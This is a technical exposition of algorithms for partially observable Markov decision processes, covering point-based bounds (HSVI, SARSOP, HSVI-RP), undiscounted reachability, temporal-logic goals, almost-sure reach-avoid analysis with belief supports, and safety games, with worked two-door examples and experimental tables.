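1. For every action a and observation z, compute the updated belief and pick the vector α_{a,z} from Γ that is best there.
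2. For every action a, combine these vectors into a new one: α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · O(z | s′, a) · α_{a,z}(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′ and observations z. R is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor.
3. Add to Γ the α_a with the highest value at b.

For reachability, the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, and γ is 1. A backup at 1/2 in the two-door problem then gives the plan "listen once and open the door the reading points to", with the vector (0.85, 0.85). A backup at 0.85 gives a plan that listens again. If the second reading agrees with the first, the agent opens the left door. If not, its belief returns to 1/2 and it uses the plan just found. This plan has the vector (0.9775, 0.7225) and is worth 0.939 at 0.85. It also raises the bound at 0.8, where the program has done no backup, from 0.85 to 0.927. After the mirror-image backup at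 0.15, a second backup at 1/2 raises the bound there to 0.939, the success probability of a majority of three readings.

Exact value iteration would produce every vector that could be best at some belief. In the worst case, one round turns |Γ| vectors into |A| · |Γ|^|O|, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations (Smith and Simmons, 2012, *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*). With three actions and four observations, as in the two-door problem, three vectors could become 243 after one round and about ten billion after two. Joelle Pineau, Geoffrey Gordon and Sebastian Thrun introduced point-based value iteration in 2003 to avoid this growth. It performs backups only at a chosen set of beliefs and adds one vector for each.

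### Upper bounds from points

For the upper bound, point-based methods store pairs of a belief and an upper bound on the value there. They don't use vectors because adding a vector to a maximum can only raise it. At any other belief they interpolate between the stored points, which is sound because the value is convex. The first points are the beliefs that assign probability 1 to a single state, with values from the underlying MDP. An update at a belief b computes the best action's value using the current upper bounds at the successor beliefs, and stores the result as a new point.

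In the version of the two-door problem where each attempt to listen sets off an alarm with probability 0.1, the upper bound starts at 1 everywhere. Updating at the belief 1/2 lowers the bound there to 0.9, and interpolation then gives 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.97 at the belief 0.85. Updates at 0.85 and 0.15 lower the bound to 0.873 at both beliefs. Two more passes over the three beliefs lower the bound at 1/2 to 0.786 and then to 0.765, which is the exact value.

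Finding the lowest interpolation requires solving a linear program at every belief. The sawtooth approximation is faster because it combines the corner points with only one other stored point at a time. It gives slightly looser bounds but takes time proportional to the number of points.

### Choosing the beliefs

HSVI (heuristic search value iteration) chooses beliefs by simulating runs from the initial belief, called trials. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, a paper first presented in 2004, describe a trial with four steps:

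1. At the current belief, take the action with the highest upper bound.
2. For each possible observation, take the gap between the bounds at the next belief, subtract the gap permitted at that depth, and multiply by the probability of the observation. Move to the belief with the largest result.
3. Stop at depth t if the gap is at most ε/γᵗ, where ε is the permitted gap at the initial belief.
4. Go back along the path and update both bounds at every belief on it.

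Choosing the action with the highest upper bound is optimistic, but if the program keeps choosing a poor action, the updates lower that action's upper bound until another action has a higher one. If the program chose by the lower bound instead, it might keep choosing a poor action forever, because further updates can only raise that action's lower bound.

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) narrows the search further by focusing on the beliefs an optimal policy visits, which are usually far fewer than those the agent could reach by acting arbitrarily. Given a set of sample beliefs that covers them, one can approximate a discounted value in time polynomial in the size of the set. Finding such a set is difficult because no one knows the optimal policy in advance, so SARSOP uses the two bounds to approximate the set. Whenever the upper bound of one action falls below the lower bound of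 another, it deletes all the beliefs it sampled by following the first action. It then discards vectors that are not the best near any remaining belief, which makes later backups faster.

SARSOP also continues a trial past HSVI's stopping point if the predicted value of a new belief would improve the lower bound at the initial belief. To predict this value, it sorts beliefs into bins by their initial upper bound and their uncertainty, and uses the average value in the new belief's bin. In the 2008 experiments, on an underwater navigation task with 2,653 states, SARSOP reached the same reward as HSVI2, the second version of HSVI, in 72 seconds instead of 720. HSVI2 was faster on a rock-sampling task in which the rover's position is always known. SARSOP has since been the usual baseline for point-based work on reachability.

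### What discounting guarantees

With a discount factor below 1, HSVI always ends with a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible. If the user stops it early, the gap between the upper and lower bounds at the initial belief still limits how much better any other policy could be.

The proof uses discounting to limit the depth of the trials. After an update, the gap at a belief is at most γ times the average gap at its successors. A successor may therefore have a gap larger by a factor of 1/γ, which is why the limit in the third step grows with depth. At some depth the limit exceeds the largest gap the bounds had at the start, and every trial must stop there. With γ = 0.95, ε = 0.01 and an initial gap of 1, this happens after 90 steps. There are finitely many paths of that length, and each trial deals with at least one belief for good, so the program ends. (The proof's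 limit on the number of updates is above 10⁹⁹ for a model with three actions and four observations, but Smith and Simmons report that HSVI is much faster in practice.)

The proofs also use discounting to show that repeated updates converge to the same value function from any starting point. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d, one round of updates over all beliefs leaves them at most γ · d apart. The error bound for point-based value iteration relies on this contraction. If every reachable belief lies within distance δ of a chosen one, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the error is at most δ/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.95 that is 400 · δ. As γ approaches 1, both the bound and the depth of the trials grow without limit.

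### A false upper bound

Adding a discount is an obvious workaround for reachability's lack of one, but it changes the value being computed. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem receives 1 for opening the safe door and each reading multiplies this reward by 0.95. Opening at a lead of one is worth 0.95 · 0.85 = 0.808. Opening at a lead of two is worth 0.847, and opening at a lead of three only 0.804, because the discount for the additional readings outweighs the gain in accuracy. HSVI or SARSOP would converge to 0.847 from both sides, although the best reachability probability is 1.

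| Discount per reading | Best lead | Reported value | Actual success probability of that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2 | 0.847 | 0.970 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 0.993 | 0.9990 |

The reported lower bound is still sound, since discounting can only understate how often a policy succeeds. The upper bound is wrong, because in every row the program's own policy succeeds with a higher probability than the bound allows. The vault's owner, who accepts a probability of entry of at most 0.9, would see an upper bound of 0.847 and conclude that the vault passes.

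Ho, Feather and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with SARSOP in *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*. In one of their models, a robot on a 20 × 20 board has to reach a target while avoiding five obstacles, and half of its moves fail. With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP's bounds were 0.028 and 0.049, but the true probability is about 0.782. The table shows higher discount factors and adds the small Refuel model. Each SARSOP run had a time limit of 900 seconds.

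| Discount factor | 20 × 20 board | Small Refuel model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.155 to 0.212 | 0.32 to 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.332 to 0.380 | 0.39 |
| 0.999 | 0.709 to 0.721 | 0.63 |
| 0.99999 | 0.781 to 0.782 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | 0 to 1 | 0.18 to 0.98 |
| none (HSVI-RP) | 0.782 to 0.783 | 0.672 |

A factor of 0.99999 gave almost the right answer on the board in under a second, but left a gap of 0.78 on the Refuel model. A user cannot know in advance which factor suits a model. Two bounds that agree closely, such as those for 0.99 on the Refuel model, may also both be far from the true value.

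### Searches that loop and bounds that stick

Setting γ to 1 makes each update sound for reachability, but the trials may then never end. This happens in the two-door problem if ε = 0.01 and the lower bound starts from the two plans that open a door immediately. Listening has an upper bound of 1 at every belief, so the program always listens. From a belief of 1/2, it moves to 0.85. A second reading that agrees with the first leads to a belief with a gap of 0.030, and one that disagrees leads back to 1/2, where the gap is 0.5. The program subtracts the permitted 0.01 from each gap and multiplies the result by the probability of the reading, which gives 0.015 and 0.125. It follows the larger value back to 1/2, then moves to 0.85 again. The original HSVI updates its bounds only after a trial has ended, so this cycle repeats forever.

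Cutting off long trials solves only part of the problem, because the upper bounds can also get stuck. Consider a graph of three beliefs, where "wait" costs nothing:

- At belief A, the agent can try to reach the target, which succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to a dead end, or it can wait, which leads to B.
- At belief B, it can wait, which leads back to A, or it can search, which leads to C.
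- The program has not explored C yet, but knows that its value is at most 0.8.

The upper bounds at A and B both start at 1. An update at A takes the larger of 0.6 and the bound at B, which is 1. An update at B takes the larger of 0.8 and the bound at A, which is also 1. Each bound keeps the other at 1, so no number of updates will lower them, although the true value cannot exceed 0.8. Since waiting always looks better than searching, the program also never visits C.

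This could not last with a discount factor of 0.95, because each update would lower the bound by 5%. After six updates, waiting at B would be worth 0.735, less than the 0.76 for searching. Without discounting, every number from 0.8 to 1 satisfies the update equations at both beliefs. The correct bound is the smallest solution, but updates that start from above may stop at a larger one.

### When every step has a cost

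*Goal-HSVI*, by Horák, Bošanský and Chatterjee, was an earlier attempt to do without discounting. It minimises the expected total cost of reaching a goal, assuming that every step has a positive cost and that the agent recognises the goal and can reach it from every state.

These assumptions limit how long a good policy can take. Let C be the highest expected cost, over all starting states, of a policy that picks actions at random, and let c be the lowest cost of a step. A policy that is still going after T steps with probability p costs at least p · T · c. If its cost is at most C, then p is at most C/(T · c). If T is large enough, the unexplored runs are therefore too unlikely to matter. Goal-HSVI cuts trials off at such a depth and keeps a list of finished histories to avoid repeating them. It also starts from the random policy, because a policy that repeats one action may never reach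 the goal and would then have infinite cost. Horák and colleagues prove that both bounds converge. With their settings, C = 20 and c = 1 would give a cut-off depth of 920 steps. In practice, they start with shallow trials and gradually increase the depth.

A 2018 experiment compared Goal-HSVI with RTDP-Bel, an older planner without Goal-HSVI's guarantees. In a maze with unreliable movement and sensing, Goal-HSVI's policy had an average cost of 14.4, and after 15 minutes its lower and upper bounds were 12.8 and 15.0. RTDP-Bel's policy had an average cost of 64.7 and failed to reach the goal within 2,000 steps in 2.5% of runs.

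The method does not carry over to the highest reachability probability. Steps carry no penalty there, so a policy can delay for any length of time without lowering its value, and the argument for the cut-off depth fails. Many models also have states from which the agent cannot reach the target, such as the bad state behind the wrong door.

### HSVI-RP

Ho and colleagues adapted HSVI to reachability probabilities. Their algorithm, HSVI-RP, uses the same vectors and points but no discount, and it handles loops explicitly:

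1. **Start.** The lower bound comes from policies that repeat one action for a limited number of steps, and the upper bound comes from the underlying MDP.
2. **Build a graph.** HSVI stores the beliefs of its trials in a tree, where the same belief can occur many times. HSVI-RP merges equal beliefs, so a loop in the model becomes a loop in the graph. Whenever a trial takes an action, the program adds all the successor beliefs.
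3. **Choose an action.** The program considers the actions whose upper bounds lie within 0.1 of the highest. To each upper bound it adds 0.01 · √N(b)/(1 + N(b, a)), where N(b) counts the visits to the belief and N(b, a) counts how often it has taken action a there. It takes the action with the highest total. This bonus favours actions it has rarely tried, which matters when many actions have the same upper bound.
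4. **Choose an observation.** The choice again depends on the gap at the next belief, with a similar bonus for beliefs that the program has seldom visited. It skips beliefs that already occur in the current trial, and if an action leads only to such beliefs, it takes another action.
5. **End the trial.** A trial ends if the gap at the current belief is at most 1% of the gap at the initial belief, or if it reaches a maximum depth. The depth starts at 200 and grows by 10 whenever several trials in a row have barely changed the bounds. The program then updates both bounds along the path.
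6. **Restart the upper bound from below.** After every ten trials, the program recomputes the upper bounds on the whole graph. Unexplored beliefs at the edge keep their upper bounds. All others temporarily drop to their lower bounds, and value iteration raises them again until they no longer change.

The last step finds the smallest solution of the update equations, which is the tightest bound that the explored graph supports. In the three-belief example, the fourth step prevents a trial from returning to A and sends it on to C. Suppose that exploring C shows its value to be at most 0.5:

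| Stage | Bound at A | Bound at B |
|---|---|---|
| Updates from above, C at most 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Restart from below, C at most 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Further updates after C falls to 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second restart from below | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The third row shows why one restart is not enough. A and B keep the bound at 0.8 even after the reason for that value is gone. The program has to restart repeatedly as the graph grows, but does so only every ten trials because each restart goes through the entire graph. As with grids, the new values are upper bounds only once value iteration has converged.

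### What is proved about HSVI-RP

Both bounds are sound at every belief after every round, because the initial bounds are sound, updating a sound bound gives another sound bound, and a restart that converges also gives a sound bound.

The lower bound converges to the value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. Ho and colleagues show that the bonuses eventually lead the program to every action and observation, so it expands all beliefs reachable within any given number of steps. At some depth the graph is large enough to contain the optimal policy. The theorem assumes that the program considers all actions, so it does not cover the experiments, where the program considers only those within 0.1 of the highest upper bound. It also doesn't cover the two-door problem, which has no optimal policy. The lower bound should still approach 1 there, because deeper exploration includes policies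 that wait for larger leads.

There is no such theorem for the upper bound. The bound converges if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, but in some models no finite exploration is enough to lower it. No algorithm can make both bounds converge for every POMDP, though the later algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues does so for posterior-deterministic POMDPs.

### How HSVI-RP compares with other tools

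In the 2024 experiments, every tool had two hours and 32 GB of memory. The columns for SAYNT and PAYNT show lower bounds, and the last column shows the upper bound from Storm's belief exploration. The 4 × 4 board is an easier version of the 20 × 20 board.

| Model | States | HSVI-RP | Time | SAYNT | PAYNT | Storm, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 board | 17 | 0.928 | under 1 s | 0.928 | 0.928 | 0.984 |
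| 20 × 20 board | 401 | 0.782 to 0.783 | 33 s | 0.667 | 0.524 | 1.0 |
| Refuel, small | 208 | 0.672 | 1.4 s | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.687 |
| Refuel, medium | 470 | 0.445 to 0.446 | 20 s | 0.445 | 0.445 | 0.509 |
| Refuel20 | 6,834 | 0.328 to 0.999 | 1,356 s | 0.204 | 0.018 | 0.999 |
| Drone | 1,226 | 0.884 to 0.957 | 7,200 s | 0.890 | 0.869 | 0.942 |

The medium Refuel model shows the benefit of having both bounds. Storm, PAYNT and SAYNT had all found policies that succeed with probability 0.445, but the best upper bound was 0.509, so a better policy might have existed. HSVI-RP proved that any improvement is at most about 0.001. SAYNT reached nearly optimal policies on four of the models within 377 seconds but kept searching until it timed out, because it could not detect that they were nearly optimal.

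HSVI-RP also needed far fewer beliefs. On the medium Refuel model, it explored about 3,700, while Storm explored 11 million to compute its upper bound. Storm explores beliefs in order of their distance from the start, whereas HSVI-RP follows promising paths to the end.

This advantage disappears when the upper bound gives no guidance. On the drone model, SAYNT found a better policy than HSVI-RP, and Storm found a better upper bound. On Refuel20, HSVI-RP found a much better policy than the other tools, but the upper bound stayed at 0.999, so the best policy could succeed up to three times as often as the one it found. Ho and colleagues attribute the slow progress on large models mainly to the restarts and to backups with many vectors. They also suspect that large groups of beliefs in which the agent can stay forever keep the upper bounds high. HSVI-RP started with a lower bound of 0 on most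 of their models, so they suggest starting it with a controller from PAYNT.

### Temporal-logic goals

One can apply HSVI-RP to the product of the POMDP and the formula's automaton if a finite run can settle the formula. Formulas about infinite runs need another step, which an early point-based method gets wrong.

In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) build the product and compute the end components of its underlying MDP. They mark the components where an agent that sees the state can satisfy the formula, give a reward of 1 for reaching a marked state, and run SARSOP with the discount factor set to 1. On a rover model with 12,545 states, the task was to collect a good rock, avoid bad ones and reach an exit. The method found lower and upper bounds of 0.979 and 0.980 in 87 seconds. On a drone model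 with 2,402 states, it ran out of memory after three and a half hours with a gap of 0.019 between the bounds.

Bouton and colleagues state that the gap can become as small as desired with unlimited time, but the convergence proof for SARSOP needs a discount factor below 1. The marked states are a more serious problem. In a variant of the two-door problem, the agent must press the safe door's button infinitely often, a single press of the other button ends the game, and the sensor is useless. An agent that could see which door is safe could press that door's button forever, so both hidden states are marked, and the method returns a probability of 1 before the agent acts. The true value is 1/2, because the agent can only guess.

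*Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) documents such a failure in a small test model, where the task is to visit certain states infinitely often and avoid others. The 2020 method returned a probability of 1, but its policy never satisfied the formula. The paper's own method rewards only success that it can certify. It looks for winning supports, which are sets of possible states from which a single policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, whichever of these states is the true one. It can find these sets on a finite graph of belief supports.

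The reward at a belief is the largest probability that the belief gives to a single winning support. In the button problem, {left door safe} and {right door safe} are both winning supports, but their union is not, since no policy presses the correct button in both cases. The reward at the initial belief is therefore 0.5. If the sensor is right 85% of the time, the reward at a lead of two is 0.970. The agent can stop there and press the favoured button forever, which guarantees that probability of success, or keep listening for a larger lead.

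To plan with this reward, *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* adapts POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which simulates many possible futures from the current belief and stores the results in a tree of histories. POMCP normally rewards individual simulated states, but this reward depends on the whole belief, so the adapted version records which states are possible at each node of the tree. A simulated state gets a reward of 1 if it belongs to the winning support that the agent would rely on at that point. At a belief that is only partly winning, the planner has an additional action, which is to stop and follow the certified policy, and compares it with exploring further. In one of the paper's examples, stopping at once guarantees a probability of 0.1, while one more action leads to a belief that guarantees 0.73.

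In the test model where the 2020 method failed, the planner found a policy with a guaranteed probability of 0.8. The planner also handled products with up to 43,200 states in about six minutes. But the guarantee is only a lower bound, and it holds at the belief where the agent switches to the certified policy. The estimate at the start of a run comes from simulation.

The lower bounds can be very loose. On a 50 × 50 board where the robot must avoid traps, the planner found a probability of 0.530 for visiting a goal infinitely often, but only 0.334 for reaching it once. Any run that completes the first task also completes the second, so the best achievable probability for the second must be at least as high. *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* attributes the discrepancy to the second task's larger automaton, which requires a deeper search and more simulations for the same accuracy. On a 120 × 120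 board, the planner found 0.058 for infinitely many visits and 0.000 for a single visit.

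## Computing where zero risk is possible

A reach-avoid specification requires reaching the goal with probability 1 and entering bad states with probability 0. The exact probabilities in the POMDP do not matter for such a specification, so a finite model can replace the infinite belief MDP. A program can then use this model, which may be enormous, to compute every situation from which zero risk is possible.

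### Why only the possible states matter

For a fixed policy, let p(s) be the probability of reaching the goal from the hidden state s, and q(s) the probability of entering a bad state. From belief b, these events have probabilities Σₛ b(s) · p(s) and Σₛ b(s) · q(s). A weighted average of probabilities is 1 only if every probability with positive weight is 1, and 0 only if every probability with positive weight is 0. The policy therefore meets the specification from b exactly when p(s) = 1 and q(s) = 0 for every state in the support of b. The sizes of the weights don't matter, so two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing.

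For a threshold such as 0.99, the weights do matter. In the two-door problem, a lead of three meets the threshold but a lead of one does not, even though both have the same support.

If a support is winning, so is every smaller support inside it. The union of two winning supports is winning only if a single policy wins from both, and no single policy wins for both possible positions of the safe door.

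The exact transition probabilities do not matter either, as long as none changes from zero to positive or from positive to zero. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) stress in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* that the designer therefore needs to know only which transitions are possible.

### The belief-support MDP

The states of the belief-support MDP are the belief supports of the POMDP. If an agent with support U takes action a and observes z, its new support contains every state with observation z that action a can reach from some state in U. Each observation that can occur has an arbitrary positive probability.

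A support counts as bad if it contains any bad state, because the agent would then be in a bad state with positive probability. It counts as a goal only if all its states are goal states. A support is winning if some policy meets the specification from it. A winning region is a set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all of them. The agent can always compute its current support, so it can combine the policies for different supports into one policy that wins from all of them.

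If n states share an observation, they form 2ⁿ − 1 supports. The two-door problem has two hidden states that look alike, plus the goal and the bad state, so it has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 supports. A board with 15 squares that look alike has 32,767. The number of supports depends mainly on how many states share an observation. One test model from Junges and colleagues has 65 states but only four observations, which gives about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports. Another has 8,108 states but 4,172 observations, which gives about 4.4 × 10¹¹. Since the problem is EXPTIME-complete, no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time in every case.

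### A goal the agent cannot recognise

Suppose a state s moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put, and that s and the goal produce the same observation. After n steps the agent is at the goal with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so it reaches the goal almost surely. But it cannot tell when it has arrived. Its belief support is {s, goal} from the first step on, so it never consists of goal states alone. The belief-support MDP therefore wrongly classifies {s} as losing.

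The missing assumption is that the agent recognises the goal when it arrives. Fijalkow and colleagues ensure this by merging the goal states into one permanent state with its own observation, which takes time linear in the size of the model. Starting from {s}, the agent's support then stays {s} until it becomes {goal}, which happens almost surely.

The new observation gives the agent no advantage. The agent receives the same observations as in the original model until it reaches the goal, when its actions stop mattering. A policy for the merged model therefore also works in the original one, where the agent keeps acting as if it had not arrived. This argument requires the goal to be permanent. If a robot can leave its goal and later collide with something, the merged model omits that risk.

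Bad states need no such assumption, because the mere possibility of being in one is enough to make a support bad.

### A chance that fades away

The belief-support MDP can be incorrect even when the agent can recognise the goal. Belly and colleagues give a POMDP with a single action in which the agent reaches a particular support almost surely in the belief-support MDP but not in the POMDP itself.

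A small model shows how this can happen. From its initial state, each step leads to a recognisable goal with probability 1/4, leads to a permanent trap with probability 1/2, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The trap looks like the initial state, so after one step without reaching the goal, the agent's support contains both. In the belief-support MDP, this support has a fixed positive chance of moving to the goal at every step, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1. In the POMDP, the chance shrinks because each step without reaching the goal makes it more likely that the agent is in the trap. The chance is 1/4 at the first step, 1/12 at the second and 1/44 at the third, and the total probability of reaching the goal is only 1/3.

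Giving the trap its own observation would repair this model, but the same error can occur without a trap. Suppose the sensor in the two-door problem always points to the right door when that door is safe, but points to the left door only 85% of the time when the left door is safe. In the belief-support MDP, an agent that keeps listening eventually gets a reading for the left door and knows that door is safe. In the POMDP, that reading never comes if the right door is safe. Opening the right door after a long series of readings for it still carries some risk, so no policy meets the specification.

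Junges and colleagues treat the POMDP and its belief-support MDP as equivalent for reach-avoid specifications, but these examples show that the equivalence does not hold in general. A correct check has to look at each possible state within a support:

1. Start with all supports that contain no bad state.
2. In each remaining support, allow an action only if every support that can follow it also remains.
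3. For every state s in a remaining support U, look for a path of allowed actions that can take the agent from s to the goal, updating the support along the way. If some state in U has no such path, remove U.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more supports disappear.

With the one-sided sensor, the agent may not open either door while either could be the safe one, so it can only listen. If the left door is safe, a reading can reveal this, and the agent can then open it. If the right door is safe, no allowed path leads to the goal, so the check removes the support.

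The supports that remain form the maximal winning region. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that a winning policy can never take an action that might lead out of this region, so the check removes no winning support. An agent that picks at random among the allowed actions wins from every remaining support. This is because the states and supports form a finite Markov chain, and such a chain reaches the goal with probability 1 if every state has a path to it.

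Reaching the goal may still take an extremely long time. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, the agent enters one of several loops without knowing which. At each step it moves on with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the start. It can leave a loop safely only from the loop's last state, and trying from any other state leads to a bad state. With loops of 2, 3 and 5 states, the agent can be sure it is in a last state only at every 30th position, since 30 is the smallest number divisible by all three. The model has 13 states, yet a winning policy needs about 3 · 2³⁰, or 3.2 billion, steps on average. Adding a fourth loop with seven states raises the average above 10⁶³.

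### Growing the region from simple policies

Many models have simple winning policies even when they have many supports. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Davies, 2015) searches for such policies with a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation, which states can then occur, and which states can reach the goal within j steps. The formula requires that no bad state can occur and that every state that can occur can reach the goal within k steps.

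The basic encoding finds a memoryless policy for one initial support, which is an NP-complete problem. Finding a policy with m memory states requires searching a POMDP m times as large. The user must choose m and k in advance. If they are too small, the solver may miss a winning policy, and if they are too large, the formula becomes unmanageable.

Junges and colleagues avoid both choices by reusing policies they have already found. They illustrate the idea with a maze in which three cells look alike. The goal lies south of the middle cell, and bad cells lie south of the two outer ones. An agent that may be in either outer cell has to go north, but in the middle cell it has to go south, and no memoryless policy can do both. However, a memoryless policy can reach the goal from the two top corners of the maze without entering the outer cells. Once the solver has found that policy, it can add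 a shortcut, an extra action that stands for "follow the known policy from here". An agent in an outer cell then only needs to go north and take the shortcut.

The full algorithm works as follows:

1. Mark all states as bad from which even an agent that sees the state cannot avoid the bad states with certainty. Find supports that are easy to recognise as winning, such as those where one action always leads into the known region.
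2. Ask the solver for a policy that wins from at least one new support. The policy may take ordinary actions and may switch to a known winning policy, either immediately or after the next action.
3. Keep the new policy's choices fixed and ask the solver whether the policy can also cover more states.
4. Add the new supports to the region. The program stores only the largest ones, since all smaller supports inside them also win.
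5. Return to step 2, and stop when the solver finds nothing new.

The formula gives each state a number, its rank, instead of setting a maximum path length k. From every state that can occur, the policy must either have some chance of moving to a state with a lower rank or switch to a known winning policy. Ranks can be arbitrarily large without making the formula longer. They also apply to individual states, so the method avoids the error with the one-sided sensor. When the right door is safe, listening never leads to a lower rank, so the solver rejects the policy.

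The region is sound after every round, so the user can stop early. Even if the algorithm runs to completion, the region may not be maximal, because some supports may be winning only under policies with more memory than the shortcuts provide. Adding memory to the model makes the method complete but brings back the exponential growth.

### Model sizes, times and regions

Junges and colleagues also tried to analyse the whole belief-support MDP with decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for functions of true-or-false variables. The MDP has one such variable for each POMDP state, recording whether the agent considers that state possible. The program splits each transition into two steps, first choosing an action and an observation and then updating all the variables, and Storm checks the result. Because Storm checks whole supports rather than the states inside them, it could accept too many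 supports on a model like the one with the one-sided sensor.

In experiments from 2020, each run had one processor core, 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. The tasks take place on square boards:

- In Rocks, a robot examines two rocks and must deliver a valuable one without collecting a dangerous one.
- Refuel is the energy-limited navigation task from the grid experiments.
- In Evade, a robot with a limited view must reach its destination without being caught by a faster agent.
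- In Avoid, a robot must keep its distance from patrols.
- In Intercept, a robot must catch an agent before it leaves the board.
- In Obstacle, a robot that does not know its position must find the exit without entering a trap.

The "One policy" column gives the time the shortcut method took to find a policy for the initial state. The 2015 encoding also computes such a policy.

| Model | States | Supports | Winning region found | Time for region | One policy | 2015 encoding, best settings | Decision diagrams |
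|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, small | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 s | 17 s | 120 s | 400 s |
| Rocks, large | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | 226 s | no result | no result |
| Refuel | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 s | 2 s | 2 s | 219 s |
| Evade | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 s | 576 s | 270 s | no result |
| Avoid | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | 40 s | 53 s | no result |
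| Intercept | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 s | 11 s | 8 s | no result |
| Obstacle | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 s | under 1 s | 195 s | no result |

Decision diagrams gave an answer on only three of the 12 models in the full experiment. Junges and colleagues report that the shortcut method's regions were maximal on their benchmarks, so the errors that both methods can make apparently did not show up there.

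The times for the 2015 encoding make it look better than it is, because the researchers first searched by hand for the smallest memory and path length that worked on each model. With two memory states and 30 steps for every model, the encoding failed on eight of the 12. Obstacle needed five memory states and 50 steps. With the right settings, the encoding can be faster than the shortcut method, as it was on Evade.

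Computing a whole region takes longer than finding one policy but covers far more situations. On Avoid, the shortcut method found its first policy after 40 seconds, with a region of 6.9 × 10¹⁰ supports. After another 12 minutes, the region was about four million times larger. A larger region gives more freedom to an agent that must stay inside it at run time.

### Games without probabilities

Counting supports is impossible when the state includes continuous quantities such as altitude or speed. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) handles such models, with infinitely many states and actions. The models are games without probabilities, in which an adversarial environment picks any next state the rules permit and the controller must stay safe in every possible run.

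For a controller that only has to avoid bad states, winning a game against the environment is the same as having zero risk, because any finite run that leads to a bad state has positive probability. The two differ when the controller must also reach a goal. If each step leads to the goal with probability 1/2, the agent reaches it with probability 1, because the probability of missing it forever is zero. In a game, the environment can prevent this by choosing the other outcome every time.

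In the paper's example, a robot flies towards a wall with two openings, one between altitudes 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. It starts at an unknown altitude between 0 and 6. Near the start, a beacon reports the altitude once, but the report is always one too high or one too low, and the robot never learns which. After that, the robot can change its altitude by at most 1 on each of six moves.

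The robot can still pass safely. It remembers the reading and adds its later movements to get a value w, so its true altitude is either w − 1 or w + 1. The robot steers w to 1.5, which puts its altitude at either 0.5 or 2.5, and both lie in an opening. Unlike in the two-door problem, a single action is safe for both possible states.

The number w is a symbolic memory abstraction, a short description of what the agent needs to remember, together with a formula for the states that each memory value allows. The formula may include some impossible states, but not too many. For example, if it allowed any altitude between w − 1 and w + 1, the robot could not rule out hitting the wall between the openings.

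The tool, Verena, analyzes safe runs of limited length and looks for a pattern in the information the controller needs. It uses this pattern to build a game whose states are memory values, which the controller can see. Verena starts with all memory values that allow only safe states, then repeatedly removes any value from which no action guarantees that the next value is among those remaining, whatever the observation. If no suitable initial value remains, Verena analyzes longer runs and tries again.

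Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems from robotics, drone and landing control, and network traffic control. It solved 29 of them, either by finding a controller or proving that none exists, with a median time of 15.6 seconds. Verena covers only safety, so a designer has to express progress as a deadline, like the wall in the example.

### Why the two-door problem has no zero-risk solution

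Three of the five supports in the two-door problem are winning: the goal, and the two in which the agent knows which door is safe. The initial support, in which either door may be safe, is losing. Both readings can occur whichever door is safe, so listening never removes a door from the support. Opening either door could lead to the bad state, so the agent is only allowed to listen, which never leads to the goal.

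If the agent only has to avoid the bad state, the initial support is winning, because the agent can listen forever. But any policy that ever opens a door has a positive risk. At a lead of 20, the probability of choosing the wrong door is below 10⁻¹⁵, but the support is still the initial support.

This holds whether the sensor is right 85% or 99.9999% of the time, because the agent needs readings that can rule out either door. The revealing signals in the version by Belly and colleagues provide this, so every support except the bad one is winning. These signals arrive in 5% of cases, so the agent has to listen 20 times on average before it can open a door.

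The result therefore depends entirely on which probabilities the designer sets to zero. If a sensor fails once in a million readings and the designer leaves this out of the model, the analysis will show zero risk when there is some. Adding a tiny error probability can also turn a winning support into a losing one, although the actual risk hardly changes.

When the agent only has to avoid bad states, there is a gap between zero risk and positive risk. Belly and colleagues prove that if no policy avoids the bad states with certainty, every policy enters one within 2ⁿ − 1 steps with probability at least β raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The number of states is n, and β is the smallest positive probability in the model. The two-door problem shows that there is no such gap when the agent must also reach a goal.

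## Building a shield for a fully observable process, and why it fails when the state is hidden

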